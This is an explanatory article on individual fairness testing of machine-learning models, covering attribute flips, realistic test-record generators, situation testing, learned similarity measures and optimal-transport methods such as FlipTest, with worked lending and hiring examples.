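No programmer would write Model 4's rule on purpose, but a decision tree can learn a similar one. For example, two trees might predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The first predicts a high income for anyone who is a husband or a wife. The second splits people by sex, then predicts a high income for men who are husbands and women who are wives. The trees agree on every real person. But when a tester changes a husband's sex, the second tree uses the women's branch and predicts a low income because he is not a wife. The second tree's flip rate is 45%, because its prediction changes for every husband and wife in the file.

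The test can also miss a real difference when the model uses a proxy for the sensitive attribute. A model that doesn't use sex might still require more savings from a "wife" than from a "husband", and flipping only the sex would change no prediction.

A changed prediction on an impossible record proves that the model uses the sensitive attribute. That may matter in itself, since American credit-scoring systems aren't allowed to use sex at all. But it doesn't prove that anyone got a worse decision because of their sex.

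A tester can investigate further by looking at similar records that do exist. The invented lender's example applicant has seven years of employment, and only 1.8% of people with seven years belong to group 0. Model 2 approves the applicant in group 1 and rejects the flipped version. At eight years, where the two groups are equally common, Model 2 still approves people in group 1 and rejects people in group 0, so the finding doesn't depend on an implausible record. Under Model 4, however, the difference disappears when the tester replaces "husband" with any other relationship.

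### What happens when testers shuffle correlated features

The same problem affects a popular way of measuring how heavily a model relies on a feature. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each person gets somebody else's value, and measures how much worse the predictions become. If the column is sex, shuffling flips the attribute for everyone who receives the other value. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue against the practice when features are correlated. In their example, a model uses both gender and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column makes the analyst evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

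Hooker and Mentch showed the effect on simulated data, where they knew how important each feature was. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and one of the others had a weight of 1.2. They made two of these five strongly correlated (0.9), drew 2,000 records and fitted random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks. Over 50 repetitions, shuffling made the two correlated features look more important than the other three with a weight of 1, and often more important than the one with a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the ranking was correct. Linear regression ranked the features correctly in both cases.

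A smaller experiment shows where the error comes from. Here the outcome depends on only one of two features, but the two are so closely correlated that the 200 training points lie near a diagonal line. Shuffling one feature moves many points into the two empty corners. A tree predicts a point's outcome by averaging the training outcomes in that point's region, and a region that reaches into an empty corner may contain training points from either end of the diagonal. The forest's predictions in the corners therefore vary with the irrelevant feature.

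Larger samples removed the distortion when correlations were weak, but strongly correlated features still ranked too high at 5,000 records, the largest sample Hooker and Mentch tried. They measured lost accuracy, whereas a flip rate counts changed predictions, but both methods run the model on the same kind of unfamiliar record. Flipping an attribute that is closely tied to other features may therefore exaggerate how much a flexible model uses that attribute on real people.

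*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the problem to extrapolation, and proposes three replacements that reduce or eliminate it. Hooker and Mentch recommend, among other things, retraining the model without the feature, or shuffling it only in ways that respect its relationship with the others. Neither option fully replaces the attribute flip. Retraining shows whether sex helps predict the outcome, but the tester wants to know how an existing model behaves. Restricted shuffling would give a husband only a sex that occurs among husbands, so he would stay male. That avoids impossible records, but it doesn't test the 45% of people in Adult who are husbands or wives.

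### How often the plain flip gives the wrong answer

Yu and colleagues tried to measure the error. They trained a model on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and generated test cases by changing only the sex. They picked 100 cases at random and judged by hand whether each changed record was natural. If a record wasn't natural, their tool let them adjust related fields and run the model again.

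In one case, the model predicted a high income for a Black male cleaner who worked 80 hours a week and whose relationship was recorded as "husband". When Yu and colleagues changed his sex to female, the prediction became unfavourable, which counts as discrimination under the basic test. When they also changed "husband" to "wife", the prediction became favourable again, which reversed the result.

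Overall, they report a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%. A false positive here is a case that the flip flagged but that showed no discrimination after adjustment, and a false negative is a case that the flip missed. If these are rates in the usual sense, only one set of whole numbers adding up to 100 fits them:

| | Discrimination after adjustment | No discrimination after adjustment |
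|---|---|---|
| Flip changed the prediction | 37 | 10 |
| Flip did not change the prediction | 14 | 39 |

The basic test was wrong in 24 cases out of 100, and it missed discrimination slightly more often than it falsely reported it. With so few cases, the margins of error on the two rates are about 11 and 12 percentage points, so the study can't establish which kind of error is more common. The cases also came from a test generator rather than a sample of real people.

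A bigger problem is that the right answers were the researchers' own judgments. Changing "husband" to "wife" is uncontroversial, but someone else might also have reduced the cleaner's 80-hour week, because fewer women work such hours, and reached a different verdict.

These judgments can vary considerably, as an exercise that Yu and colleagues gave to 17 students shows. Each student received a record with the sex changed from male to female and could edit up to seven fields to try to turn a favourable decision into an unfavourable one. Nine succeeded. In 12 assessments of the results, other students always judged the new record realistic, but in six they judged it no longer close to the original person. The students editing the records were also looking for a failure, and being allowed to edit up to seven fields gave them many chances to find one. A fair comparison therefore needs a record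 that is realistic and differs from the original only in ways that the change of sex justifies.

### Should testers use only realistic records?

Galhotra and colleagues, who built Themis, prefer to test the full range of inputs, because software may discriminate on some possible applications but not on applications like those from a bank's present customers. This matters partly because a model that passes on this year's applicants may fail when the bank opens branches elsewhere and its customers change.

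They don't dismiss realistic testing, though. They call what a test finds on a particular population "apparent discrimination" and consider it important to measure.

*Latent Imitator* takes the opposite view, that unnatural records may give a false picture of a model's fairness because such people are unlikely to appear in practice. One of its experiments also suggests that realistic starting records don't always hide the problem. For one neural network trained on Adult, flipping race changed 7.13% of predictions on randomly generated records but 16.31% on the records in the data set. For a network tested on age, the figures were 10.72% and 26.92%. In these cases, random generation made the models look fairer. (The starting records in the data set were real, but their flipped versions may not have been realistic.)

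Filtering out rare records also risks removing people whose combination of features is unusual for their sex. They may be especially exposed to unequal treatment because the model has seen few similar people. Du and Chen impose no rules about which values may accompany a sensitive attribute, arguing that such rules can themselves discriminate. They give the example of very talented students who graduate from university very young. A rule that tied age to education would remove these students from the test.

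How many records a filter removes depends on which group the tester starts with. Suppose 1,000 applicants work in an occupation where only 20 are women, and a model approves all the men and rejects all the women. The tester changes each applicant's sex and keeps the changed record only if someone in that occupation has at least a 5% chance of being the new sex. If the tester starts with the men, the filter removes all 980 changed records, because the chance of being a woman is about 2%. If the tester starts with the women, all 20 changed records pass, because most people in the occupation are men, and every prediction changes. Changing records in both directions therefore keeps the smaller group in the test.

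Those 20 women can still be easy to miss in the overall flip rate, because they add only 0.2 percentage points to it in a file of 10,000 applicants. A tester who worries about unusual people should look for real ones and report their results separately.

This doesn't work for impossible records, since there is no real person to start from. Critics of unrestricted testing can fairly reply that a model harms nobody by rejecting people who cannot exist, and that counting such rejections inflates the apparent number of victims. But this is true only while the record stays impossible. Model 4's rule harms nobody if every husband on the lender's forms is male, but it will reject real applicants if the lender later lets a woman married to a woman choose "husband". It makes sense to fix a rule like this when a test finds it, but not to include it in an estimate of how many people the model currently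 treats unequally.

### Generators that look for natural failures

Some researchers have tried to avoid the choice by building generators that find failing records and keep them realistic. The tool in *Latent Imitator*, called LIMI, uses a generative adversarial network. This is a pair of neural networks in which one turns lists of random numbers into artificial records while the other tries to tell those records from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the artificial records more lifelike. LIMI then works as follows:

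1. It draws a million lists of random numbers, z, turns each into a record and collects the tested model's prediction for it.
2. It discards predictions with a confidence score below 0.7, balances the favourable and unfavourable ones, and finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of lists. The boundary has the equation w·z + b = 0, where w has length 1 and is perpendicular to the boundary.
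3. It moves each of the million lists straight to the boundary, using z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w.
4. The flat boundary only approximates the model's real one, so LIMI also tries a point on either side, z₀ + 0.3w and z₀ − 0.3w.
5. It turns these points into records, flips the sensitive attribute and saves the first record in each trio whose prediction changes.

Like some earlier tools, LIMI searches near the model's decision boundary, where changing the sensitive attribute is most likely to change the decision. Those tools edit a record's fields directly, which can produce odd combinations. LIMI instead changes the random numbers that a network turns into records, so the fields stay roughly consistent with one another.

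*Latent Imitator* scores naturalness from 0 to 100%. Half the score measures how closely each column's distribution matches the real data, and the other half measures how closely the relationships between pairs of columns match. The table compares four tools that tested a neural network trained on Adult by flipping sex. One of them, ExpGA, repeatedly combines and alters promising records.

| Tool | Naturalness | Failing records found within an hour |
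|---|---|---|
| ExpGA | 41.2% | 40,877 |
| Aequitas | 50.5% | 3,484 |
| NeuronFair | 63.9% | 12,791 |
| LIMI | 81.0% | 86,065 |

LIMI's naturalness was between 80% and 83% for all seven combinations of data set and attribute. For race in Adult, retraining on LIMI's failing records reduced the flip rate on the original records from 16.31% to 8.63%, but also reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

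However, the naturalness score covers only the first record in each pair. LIMI makes the second record in step 5 by flipping only the sensitive attribute, after it has finished making the first one realistic. If the first record is an ordinary husband, the second is a female husband, and the score does not reflect this. In *TabChange*, Dahal and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier generators that aim for natural records.

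*Latent Imitator* offers a partial defence. It reports that the sensitive attributes have no significant correlation with other features, and that the average correlation for Adult is only 0.09. But an average over many columns can be low even when one relationship is very strong, such as the one between sex and being a "husband" or "wife". The figure also comes from Spearman's rank correlation, which requires values with a meaningful order, and categories such as "husband", "wife" and "own child" don't have one.

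### Using causes to guide the search

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, by Du and Chen, adds a step to existing generators. An algorithm first uses the training data to infer a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. The tool, CausalFT, then picks the feature that the sensitive attribute appears to affect most strongly. In the Adult dataset, that feature is relationship when the sensitive attribute is sex.

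During the search, CausalFT lets the two records in a pair differ in two features, such as sex and relationship, and holds those two fixed while it varies the rest. Du and Chen say that about 24% of the resulting pairs break the usual definition, because they differ in more than the sensitive attribute. CausalFT tries to repair each of these pairs by searching the test data for a record that differs from one member of the pair only in the sensitive attribute, and it succeeds about 81% of the time.

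Adding CausalFT improved the generators in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons (93%). In one comparison, NeuronFair found 3,440 failing records among 10,000 with CausalFT and 3,020 without it. In 64% of comparisons, CausalFT also beat a version that chose the related feature by correlation, and it performed about equally well in another 34%.

These results show that the causal graph helps the search, not that the graph is correct. In Du and Chen's graph for Adult, age affects gender through marital status, but marital status doesn't change a person's sex.

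CausalFT also doesn't make both records realistic. After the repair, one record is supposed to come from the test data, and the other differs from it only in the sensitive attribute, as in the basic test. The search may allow "husband" to become "wife", but the repair requires the two records to have the same relationship again.

The published counts even make it doubtful that every pair includes a real person. One data set, on crime, has 2,215 records, about 665 of them for testing. If sex has two values, the test records can form at most 665 different pairs, yet Du and Chen report an average of 2,573 for one neural network even without CausalFT.

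### Changing the second record as well

A few methods also change other features of the second record. *Fairness Testing: A Comprehensive Survey and Analysis of Trends* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes RULER, a tool that lets the other features differ within a small range. A small range is little help with categories such as "husband" and "wife", because neither is a slightly larger or smaller value of the other. Akash and colleagues update dependent fields when they test their simulated programs, but they also use Themis for neural networks, and Themis does not change those fields.

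TabChange, the 2026 tool by Dahal and colleagues, learns the adjustments from data. It measures how much information each other feature carries about the attribute. If the relationship is weak, it flips only the attribute. If it is strong, one neural network compresses the record into a short list of numbers, and a second predicts the attribute from that list. Training rewards the first network for making those predictions less accurate, which removes information about the attribute from the list. A third network then rebuilds the full record from the list and the new value of the attribute.

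Dahal and colleagues count a changed record as a success if it is both natural and closer to the original than the records that competing methods produce. By this measure, TabChange did better than those methods in 8 of 11 tests that changed one attribute and in 3 of 4 that changed several.

If TabChange's first step compares the attribute with one column at a time, it can miss many weak relationships that together reveal a person's group, and then choose a plain flip even though the resulting record is implausible. A model can also behave differently on synthetic records than on real ones, so a pass on generated pairs doesn't prove that it treats real people equally.

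Even when TabChange produces a realistic pair, a changed prediction is harder to interpret than one from changing the sensitive attribute alone. Suppose the tool changes a record's sex from male to female and also reduces the weekly hours, because women in the data work fewer hours on average. If the model then predicts a lower income, the cause may be the change in sex, the change in hours or both. The tester can separate these by changing one field at a time, but some of the intermediate records may be as unrealistic as the ones the tool was meant to avoid. The tester also can't tell from the data whether the hours should have changed, because a correlation between sex and hours doesn't establish that this person would have worked less as a woman.

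## Comparing with a similar real person from the other group

A tester can look for a real person in the other group who resembles the first, instead of inventing the second record. Because that person exists, the record is clearly possible, and the tester doesn't have to work out which entries should change along with sex or race. But someone has to define similarity, and that choice can decide the test's result before anyone runs the model.

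### The attribute flip as a measure of similarity

Dwork and colleagues propose a similarity rule that the gap D between two people's outcome probabilities, M(x) and M(y), may be no larger than the distance d between the people: D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

One choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability across all outcomes. If one applicant has a 2% chance of approval and another has a 10% chance, D is 0.08. Dwork and colleagues also consider the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities, which is much stricter about rare outcomes. The second applicant is five times as likely to be approved, so D by this measure is log 5, or about 1.6.

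This rule becomes an attribute flip if d is 0 for two records that agree on everything except A, and 1 for any other pair. The rule then requires identical probabilities at distance 0 but places no limit on pairs at distance 1, because total variation never exceeds 1. Verma and Rubin point out this equivalence, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls the similarity rule a generalisation of the flip test. The flip's measure of similarity is very crude, because it puts two applicants whose savings differ by one dollar as far apart as a surgeon and someone who has never worked.

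Verma and Rubin also tried a distance based on age, dividing the difference between two ages by 56 years, the largest difference in German Credit. For each applicant in the test data, they made five copies with different ages and compared the predicted probabilities of good credit.

| Age difference | Difference allowed, d | Average difference in probability | Cases that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
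| 5 years | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0% |
| 10 years | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 15 years | 0.27 | 0.10 | 1.8% |
| 20 years | 0.36 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 25 years | 0.45 | 0.3 | 6.7% |

The model looks fairly good here because, under this distance, two otherwise identical people who are 25 years apart can differ by as much as 45 percentage points in their predicted probability without breaking the rule. If the tester halved the distance, the same predictions would break the rule for the average pair at 20 and 25 years. If age shouldn't matter at all, the limit is zero and every difference in these predictions breaks the rule.

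This distance would also make little sense for real applicants. It puts any two 30-year-olds at distance zero, so the model would have to give them the same probability whatever their finances. Verma and Rubin avoided this by copying each applicant's other entries unchanged, but the copies can be as unrealistic as flipped records. For example, if a 40-year-old has spent seven years in the same job, a copy with the age changed to 15 describes someone who started that job at eight.

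### Situation testing

Situation testing compares real people. It takes its name from a legal technique that compares pairs of similar people who differ in a sensitive attribute. Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, apply the idea to files of past decisions. Suppose a woman complains that a lender rejected her because of her sex. The tester then takes these steps:

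1. Choose the features that count towards similarity and a distance that combines them.
2. Find the k women and the k men who are closest to her.
3. Calculate the share of each set that the lender rejected, p₁ for the women and p₂ for the men.
4. Check whether p₁ − p₂ is larger than chance would explain.

For the last step, an approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96·√(p₁(1 − p₁)/k + p₂(1 − p₂)/k).

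If the lender rejected 12 of the 15 nearest women and 6 of the 15 nearest men, the gap is 40 percentage points and the margin of error is 32 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With k = 5 and the same rejection rates, the margin is about 55 points and the gap could easily be due to chance. A larger k gives a smaller margin but includes people less like the complainant.

A tester who repeats this for many people will get some false alarms. At this level of confidence, about 25 of 1,000 women whom a lender treated fairly would seem to have suffered discrimination.

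Ruggieri and Turini label each person whose neighbours show a significant gap, then train a classifier on the labels to find where discrimination occurs. To prevent a new model from learning this discrimination, they change the decisions for the labelled people before training.

Situation testing needs only a file of decisions, so it works even if the tester can't run the model, or if a human made the decisions. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, point out that comparing several people also helps distinguish a pattern from an isolated case. But they object to comparing a woman who earns 35,000 with men who earn about the same, because this ignores any effect of gender on her salary. Their version instead compares her with men who resemble her causal counterfactual.

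### A matching method for credit models

Popoola and Sheppard match each person with a single counterpart. They use only features that reflect ability to repay, are legal to use in lending and are not strong proxies for a sensitive attribute. Income, credit score and length of employment typically qualify, but home address does not.

The counterpart is the nearest person in the other group, a′, with the same recorded outcome, y. This is the person i who minimises

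‖x_F − xᵢ_F‖, where aᵢ = a′ and yᵢ = y.

F is the set of permitted features, and the bars stand for straight-line distance after rescaling. A person goes unmatched, and is left out of the audit, if the other group contains nobody with the same outcome or if the nearest such person is farther away than a limit the tester sets. Popoola and Sheppard report neither the limit they used nor the share of people who went unmatched.

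The search compares only the features in F, but the model receives the counterpart's whole record, so zip codes can differ within a pair. If a model uses zip code as a proxy for race, its predictions for the two people may differ even though race is not among its inputs, which an attribute flip would not detect.

Two real people of different races also differ in ways unrelated to race, so a different prediction for one pair proves little. To estimate how much disagreement these other differences cause, the tester can also match people within the same group, about as closely as the pairs from different groups. If 12% of the pairs from different groups get different predictions, but so do 11% of the pairs from the same group, race explains little of the disagreement.

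Popoola and Sheppard mainly use their pairs to look for models that reach the same decision about both people for different reasons. They compare how much each feature contributed to each person's prediction. By this measure, a standard neural network trained on German Credit gave about 68% of people the same prediction as their counterpart but with different feature contributions. That figure is hard to interpret because the dataset's coding mixes single men with women. Popoola and Sheppard also acknowledge that contributions can differ simply because the two people's features differ.

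They also say that their matches are not causal counterfactuals, and that experts have to choose F, which makes the results partly subjective. For the Adult data, for example, they match on capital gains and losses, weekly hours and occupation, and exclude education and marital status as possible proxies. But men and women also differ in their hours and occupations, and the article lists some occupations among the features to leave out.

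### When the recorded outcome is biased

Popoola and Sheppard pair up people who have the same recorded outcome so that both are equally creditworthy. This works only if the outcome measures creditworthiness. If it is a past decision, it may reflect the discrimination the tester wants to find.

Suppose a lender used to approve men who scored at least 50 and women who scored at least 60. The lender rejected a woman with a score of 55, so she can only be paired with a rejected man, who must have scored below 50. A new model that has learned the old rule rejects both. The pair shows no difference, even though the model would have approved a man with her score.

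The two predictions in a pair can differ only if the model gets at least one person's recorded outcome wrong. A model that reproduces every past decision will therefore give both people in every pair the same prediction, however unfair those decisions were. On recent American mortgage data, Popoola and Sheppard's standard network had an F1 score of 0.989, where 1 means no errors, so few pairs are likely to have received different predictions, whether or not past lending was fair.

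Repayment is a better measure of creditworthiness, but lenders observe it only for people they approved, as Popoola and Sheppard note. In the example, the file would contain no repayment history for women who scored between 50 and 60, the people the old rule harmed. A new applicant has no recorded outcome, so this method can't find them a counterpart when the lender makes its decision.

### Matching the lender's applicant

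The invented lender's applicant is in group 1 and has seven years of employment. Suppose the lender's file contains 1,000 people from group 0, only about one of whom has seven years or less. The closest match will typically be within a month of seven years, but that person is an outlier in group 0. If the file has only 100 people from group 0, the closest match's employment typically differs from the applicant's by more than six months.

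Outliers are risky matches because records contain errors. If errors cause 10% of the variance in recorded employment within each group, people recorded as having worked seven years have actually worked about 7.3 years on average in group 0 and about 6.9 in group 1. The same entry therefore tends to understate employment in group 0 and overstate it in group 1.

An average member of group 1, who has worked for six years, is even harder to match. There is less than a 10% chance that any of the 1,000 people in group 0 is within three months of six years. A strict distance limit would remove the most ordinary members of group 1 from the audit, while a loose limit would match them with people who have worked longer.

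Loose matches can also make a model appear to use the attribute when it does not. Suppose the tester applies situation testing to Model 1, the eight-year rule, with k = 30. The applicant's 30 nearest neighbours in group 1 all have about seven years of employment, and Model 1 rejects them all. The 30 nearest in group 0 have up to 8.1 years, and Model 1 approves the seven or so who have at least eight years. The rejection rates are 100% in group 1 and 77% in group 0. This 23-point gap exceeds the margin of error of about 15 points, so the test flags Model 1, even though it always treats people with the same length of employment alike.

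When the counterpart has exactly seven years of employment, Model 1 passes the test and Model 2 fails. Matching on employment thus treats the four-year gap between the groups as a legitimate reason for different outcomes. If discriminatory hiring caused the gap, Model 1 carries the effects of that discrimination into lending, and this comparison can't detect it.

Popoola and Sheppard's criteria don't resolve the problem. Length of employment reflects ability to repay, and lenders may use it, but here it also identifies a person's group 97.7% of the time. If testers exclude it as a proxy, they have nothing left to match on.

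### Learning similarity from people

Dwork and colleagues suggest asking experts how similar two people are, but 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs. They expect machine learning to help with pairs from the same group, but think that pairs from different groups, the ones a discrimination test depends on, may need human insight.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use an easier question: is person i more like person j or person k? They assume that the distance has the form

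d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀK(x − y),

where K is a table of weights for the features and their combinations. Experts may make mistakes, especially when the two distances are similar. The chance that an expert picks j is

1 / (1 + exp(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²)).

This is 50% if j and k are equally close to i, and 73% if the squared distances are 1 and 2. The algorithm searches for the K that makes the experts' answers most likely.

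In experiments on artificial data and on real data about employment, credit cards and diabetes, the algorithm came close to the true K. Olson and colleagues also trained classifiers with the estimated distance, and the fairness scores differed by less than 1% when measured with the true distance. However, a computer generated all the answers from a randomly chosen K, so the experiments show that the algorithm can recover a consistent measure of similarity, but not that people have one. For 120 artificial people, the algorithm used about 840,000 answers, which would take one person roughly 2,300 hours at ten seconds each.

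This kind of distance can represent either view of the lender's applicants. With one choice of K, the distance is the difference in X, so seven years in group 1 matches seven years in group 0. With another, it is the difference in X + 4A, so seven years in group 1 matches eleven in group 0. The experts' answers about people from different groups would determine which distance the algorithm learns.

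Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, showed 234 participants 14 pairs of Maryland defendants with similar criminal histories. In most pairs, the defendants differed in race, sex and age. Participants learned that an AI model had rated one defendant low risk and the other high risk, and judged whether this was fair. Some saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw the defendants' race, age or sex. If people accepted different ratings more often after seeing race, this would suggest that race made similar defendants look dissimilar, and that a good measure should leave race out.

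Participants called the different ratings fair 54% of the time when they saw only criminal histories, 56% when they also saw race, 58% with age and 54% with sex. None of the differences was statistically significant. The 54% for criminal histories alone suggests that many participants didn't find the defendants very similar.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity measure should include age and sex but ignore race. Their survey found no significant effect for any of the three, so they base this distinction on legal and moral arguments. American courts scrutinise racial classifications more strictly than those based on sex or age. And if race added to the distance between two otherwise identical defendants, the measure might be used to justify giving them opposite ratings.

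Another option is to learn the weights from data. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that does this for situation testing. If the data consist of past decisions, though, a feature may predict them well because earlier decision makers used it to discriminate. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) also warns that a measure learned from human judgements can absorb people's implicit biases.

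### Does choosing the features decide the answer?

Fleisher objects more broadly that measuring similarity requires first deciding which features are relevant, which is already a moral judgement about fairness. The rule therefore can't define fairness, because it relies on a prior judgement about what is fair. Following the rule also isn't enough to make a model fair. Dwork and colleagues note that a model always satisfies it by giving everyone the same probabilities, even if the model rejects everyone.

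Fleisher also doubts that a single number can always represent similarity. A university might be torn between an outstanding researcher and an outstanding teacher. If the two were equal on one common scale, one more published article should settle the choice, but the university may remain just as torn. Some moral values may be similarly impossible to trade off against one another.

Missing information also makes similarity hard to measure in practice. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), the right measure will often not be a simple function of the features in the data. For instance, the lender's file does not record whether someone worked for only seven years because employers turned them away.

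*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes two versions of the similarity rule that rest on different moral assumptions. One compares people's features as they are. The other first adjusts the features for group membership, which suits the view that unjust structures caused the gap. Model 1 passes the first version, and Model 2 can pass the second.

These are good reasons not to treat a matched comparison as neutral, but they don't favour the attribute flip. The flip also depends on a moral choice, because it treats every feature except A as a legitimate basis for the decision. A tester who lists the features used for matching at least lets other people challenge the list, and can show how the result changes with a different one. Fleisher would also keep the similarity rule as one tool among several.

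A tester who doubts that the employment gap is legitimate can compare people by their position within their own group. Dwork and colleagues connect this idea with affirmative action. If unequal access to resources has held a group back, it may be more appropriate to compare its strongest members with the strongest members of the other group. The applicant has more years of employment than 84% of group 1, and someone in the same position in group 0 has eleven years. Such people are easy to find, since about 120 of the 1,000 people in group 0 are within three months of eleven years, while only two or three are that close to seven years.

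## Mapping a person to the corresponding place in the other group

With a single feature, such as years of employment in the invented lender's data, a tester can rank both groups and find the person at the same position in the other group. Real records have many features, and there is no obvious way to rank people by income, age and savings at once. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics, extends this matching to several features.

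### Pairing two groups at the lowest cost

*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) explains transport with piles of sand. Each group's distribution is a pile, and a transport plan specifies where every grain of one pile must go to build the other. Many plans can do this, and the optimal one has the lowest total cost, where the cost of moving a grain depends on how far it travels. The place where a person's grain lands is their transported counterpart.

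Suppose three people in group 1 have worked for 5, 6 and 7 years, and three in group 0 for 9, 10 and 11. Pairing them in order moves everyone by four years. If the cost is the square of the distance, the total is 16 + 16 + 16 = 48. Pairing them in reverse order costs 36 + 16 + 4 = 56. (Squaring matters here, because the plain distances add up to 12 either way.)

The same is true of any two pairs. If x₁ < x₂ in one group and y₁ < y₂ in the other, pairing x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁ costs

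2(x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁)

more than pairing them in order. This is always positive, so with one feature and a squared cost, the optimal plan preserves everyone's rank.

In general, the optimal map T minimises the average of ‖x − T(x)‖² among all maps that turn one group's distribution into the other's. With one feature, the map from group 1 to group 0 is

T(x) = F₀⁻¹(F₁(x)),

where F₀(x) and F₁(x) are the shares of each group with a value of x or less. For the applicant, F₁(7) is 84.1%. In group 0, 84.1% of people have eleven years or less, so T(7) = 11. The two bell curves have the same shape, so everyone else in group 1 also gains four years.

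The table shows how often the lender's decision about someone in group 1 changes under three different comparisons.

| Comparison | Model 1 (eight years for everyone) | Model 2 (eleven years in group 0, seven in group 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same years, other group | 0% | 15.9% |
| Transported counterpart | 95.4% | 0% |
| Random member of group 0 | 95.6% | 26.7% |

Transport reverses the verdict of the attribute flip. Model 1 now fails for almost everyone in group 1, while Model 2 passes.

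The last row shows why realistic counterparts aren't enough. Giving each person the employment history of a random member of group 0 reproduces that group's distribution exactly, but it discards the person's rank, so people with four years and people with eight would get the same range of counterparts. De Lara and colleagues reject this pairing because it removes any connection between a person and their counterpart. Here it changes more than a quarter of Model 2's decisions, even though Model 2 treats people of equal rank alike.

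When a record has several features, the map changes them together. De Lara and colleagues used the body measurements of 247 men and 260 women to find the female counterpart of Bob, who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. Changing only his sex would produce a woman with an unusual combination of height and weight. The transport map produced a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg, who is still tall but more typical of the women in the data.

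A one-to-one pairing may not exist if the groups differ in size or many people share the same values. The plan can then match a person to several counterparts, each with its own weight.

### FlipTest

In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) used optimal transport to test models for fairness. Their cost function is the squared L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two records across all features and squares the total. They chose it because it gave reliable results in their experiments, but testers can substitute another.

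Finding the exact optimal pairing is slow for large groups, and it gives no counterpart for anyone outside the sample. FlipTest therefore approximates the map with a generative adversarial network, the kind of paired network that LIMI uses to make lifelike records. Here the generator, G, starts from a real person's record instead of random numbers. To map women to men, training minimises

(1/n) Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) Σ c(x, G(x)).

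D is the other network's score, which is higher when the generated record looks less like real men's records, and c is the cost of the move. λ sets how much the cost matters relative to realism.

The tester then runs the model on each woman and her counterpart and collects the women whose predictions differ from their counterparts'. Black and colleagues call this set the flipset. In a hiring test, the positive flipset contains women the model would hire but whose counterparts it would reject. The negative flipset contains rejected women whose counterparts it would hire.

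Finally, a transparency report ranks the features by how much and how consistently they differ between the people in a flipset and their counterparts. The top features are the first ones to investigate, but they may not cause the different predictions. A feature can differ just because it is correlated with one that the model uses.

The network's errors can also put people in the flipsets. To see how many, Black and colleagues mapped between two groups that had the same distribution on every feature the model used. A perfect map would have left those features unchanged and produced no flips. They made the test harder by training the model on random labels, which gave it a very irregular boundary. Of 10,000 people, 167 were in the positive flipset and 148 in the negative one, about 3% in total.

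### A hiring model with similar rates for men and women

One test used artificial data with two features, work experience and hair length. The hiring model did not take sex as an input, so changing a person's recorded sex would not have changed its decision. Its training method aimed to equalise hiring rates between men and women, and the model hired 27% of 10,000 men and 30% of 10,000 women.

Despite these similar rates, the model rejected 715 women whose counterparts it hired and hired 1,215 women whose counterparts it rejected. The disadvantaged women had 1.3 standard deviations less experience than their counterparts, while the advantaged women had hair 1.6 standard deviations longer than theirs. The model gave hair length a weight of 1.4 and experience a weight of 1.2, which confirms that it raised women's hiring rate partly by rewarding long hair. This helped long-haired people of both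 sexes and hurt short-haired women.

### Why equal flipsets mean demographic parity

Suppose each group has n people and the map pairs them one to one. Let B be the number of pairs in which the model hires both people, and let F⁺ and F⁻ be the sizes of the positive and negative flipsets. Then

women hired = B + F⁺,
men hired = B + F⁻.

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that F⁺ − F⁻ is the difference between the numbers of women and men hired. The flipsets are therefore the same size exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity.

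This argument only requires the map to use each man once, whatever the distances between people. A random pairing would therefore give the same difference in flipset sizes as the optimal one. A tester who reports only that one flipset is larger than the other has measured the gap in hiring rates indirectly.

It also provides a check on the network. Hiring rates of 30% and 27% imply a difference of about 300 women, or at most 400 allowing for rounding, but the network's flipsets differ in size by 500. Black and colleagues also trained a second network to map men to women, and it gave a difference of 301.

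The pairing affects who is in the flipsets and how many people they contain. With these hiring rates, a one-to-one pairing could produce different decisions for anywhere from 3% to 57% of pairs. Random pairing would give about 41%, and FlipTest gave 19%. Large flipsets of similar size can reveal unequal treatment that group rates hide. For example, Galhotra and colleagues imagine loan software that picks 30% of each group, choosing green applicants by savings and purple applicants at random. If a tester maps purple applicants to green ones by savings, each flipset contains about 21% of the purple applicants.

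Someone who wants a model to pass can exploit the choice of pairing. De Lara and colleagues prove that for any classifier with demographic parity, there is a transport plan under which the classifier treats both people in every pair alike. The plan only has to match approved people with approved people and rejected people with rejected people. Even the loan software passes under such a plan. De Lara and colleagues warn that this allows "fair-washing" and argue that testers must be able to justify their choice of plan.

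### Policing and law school

The Chicago Strategic Subject List is arrest data that the city used to predict who would be involved in a shooting. Black and colleagues used it to build a deliberately biased classifier based only on age and number of drug arrests. Black people in the data had more drug arrests on average. They then mapped black people to white counterparts. The classifier rated 1,290 black people as high risk but their counterparts as low risk, and did the opposite for only four. The transparency report correctly ranked drug arrests first.

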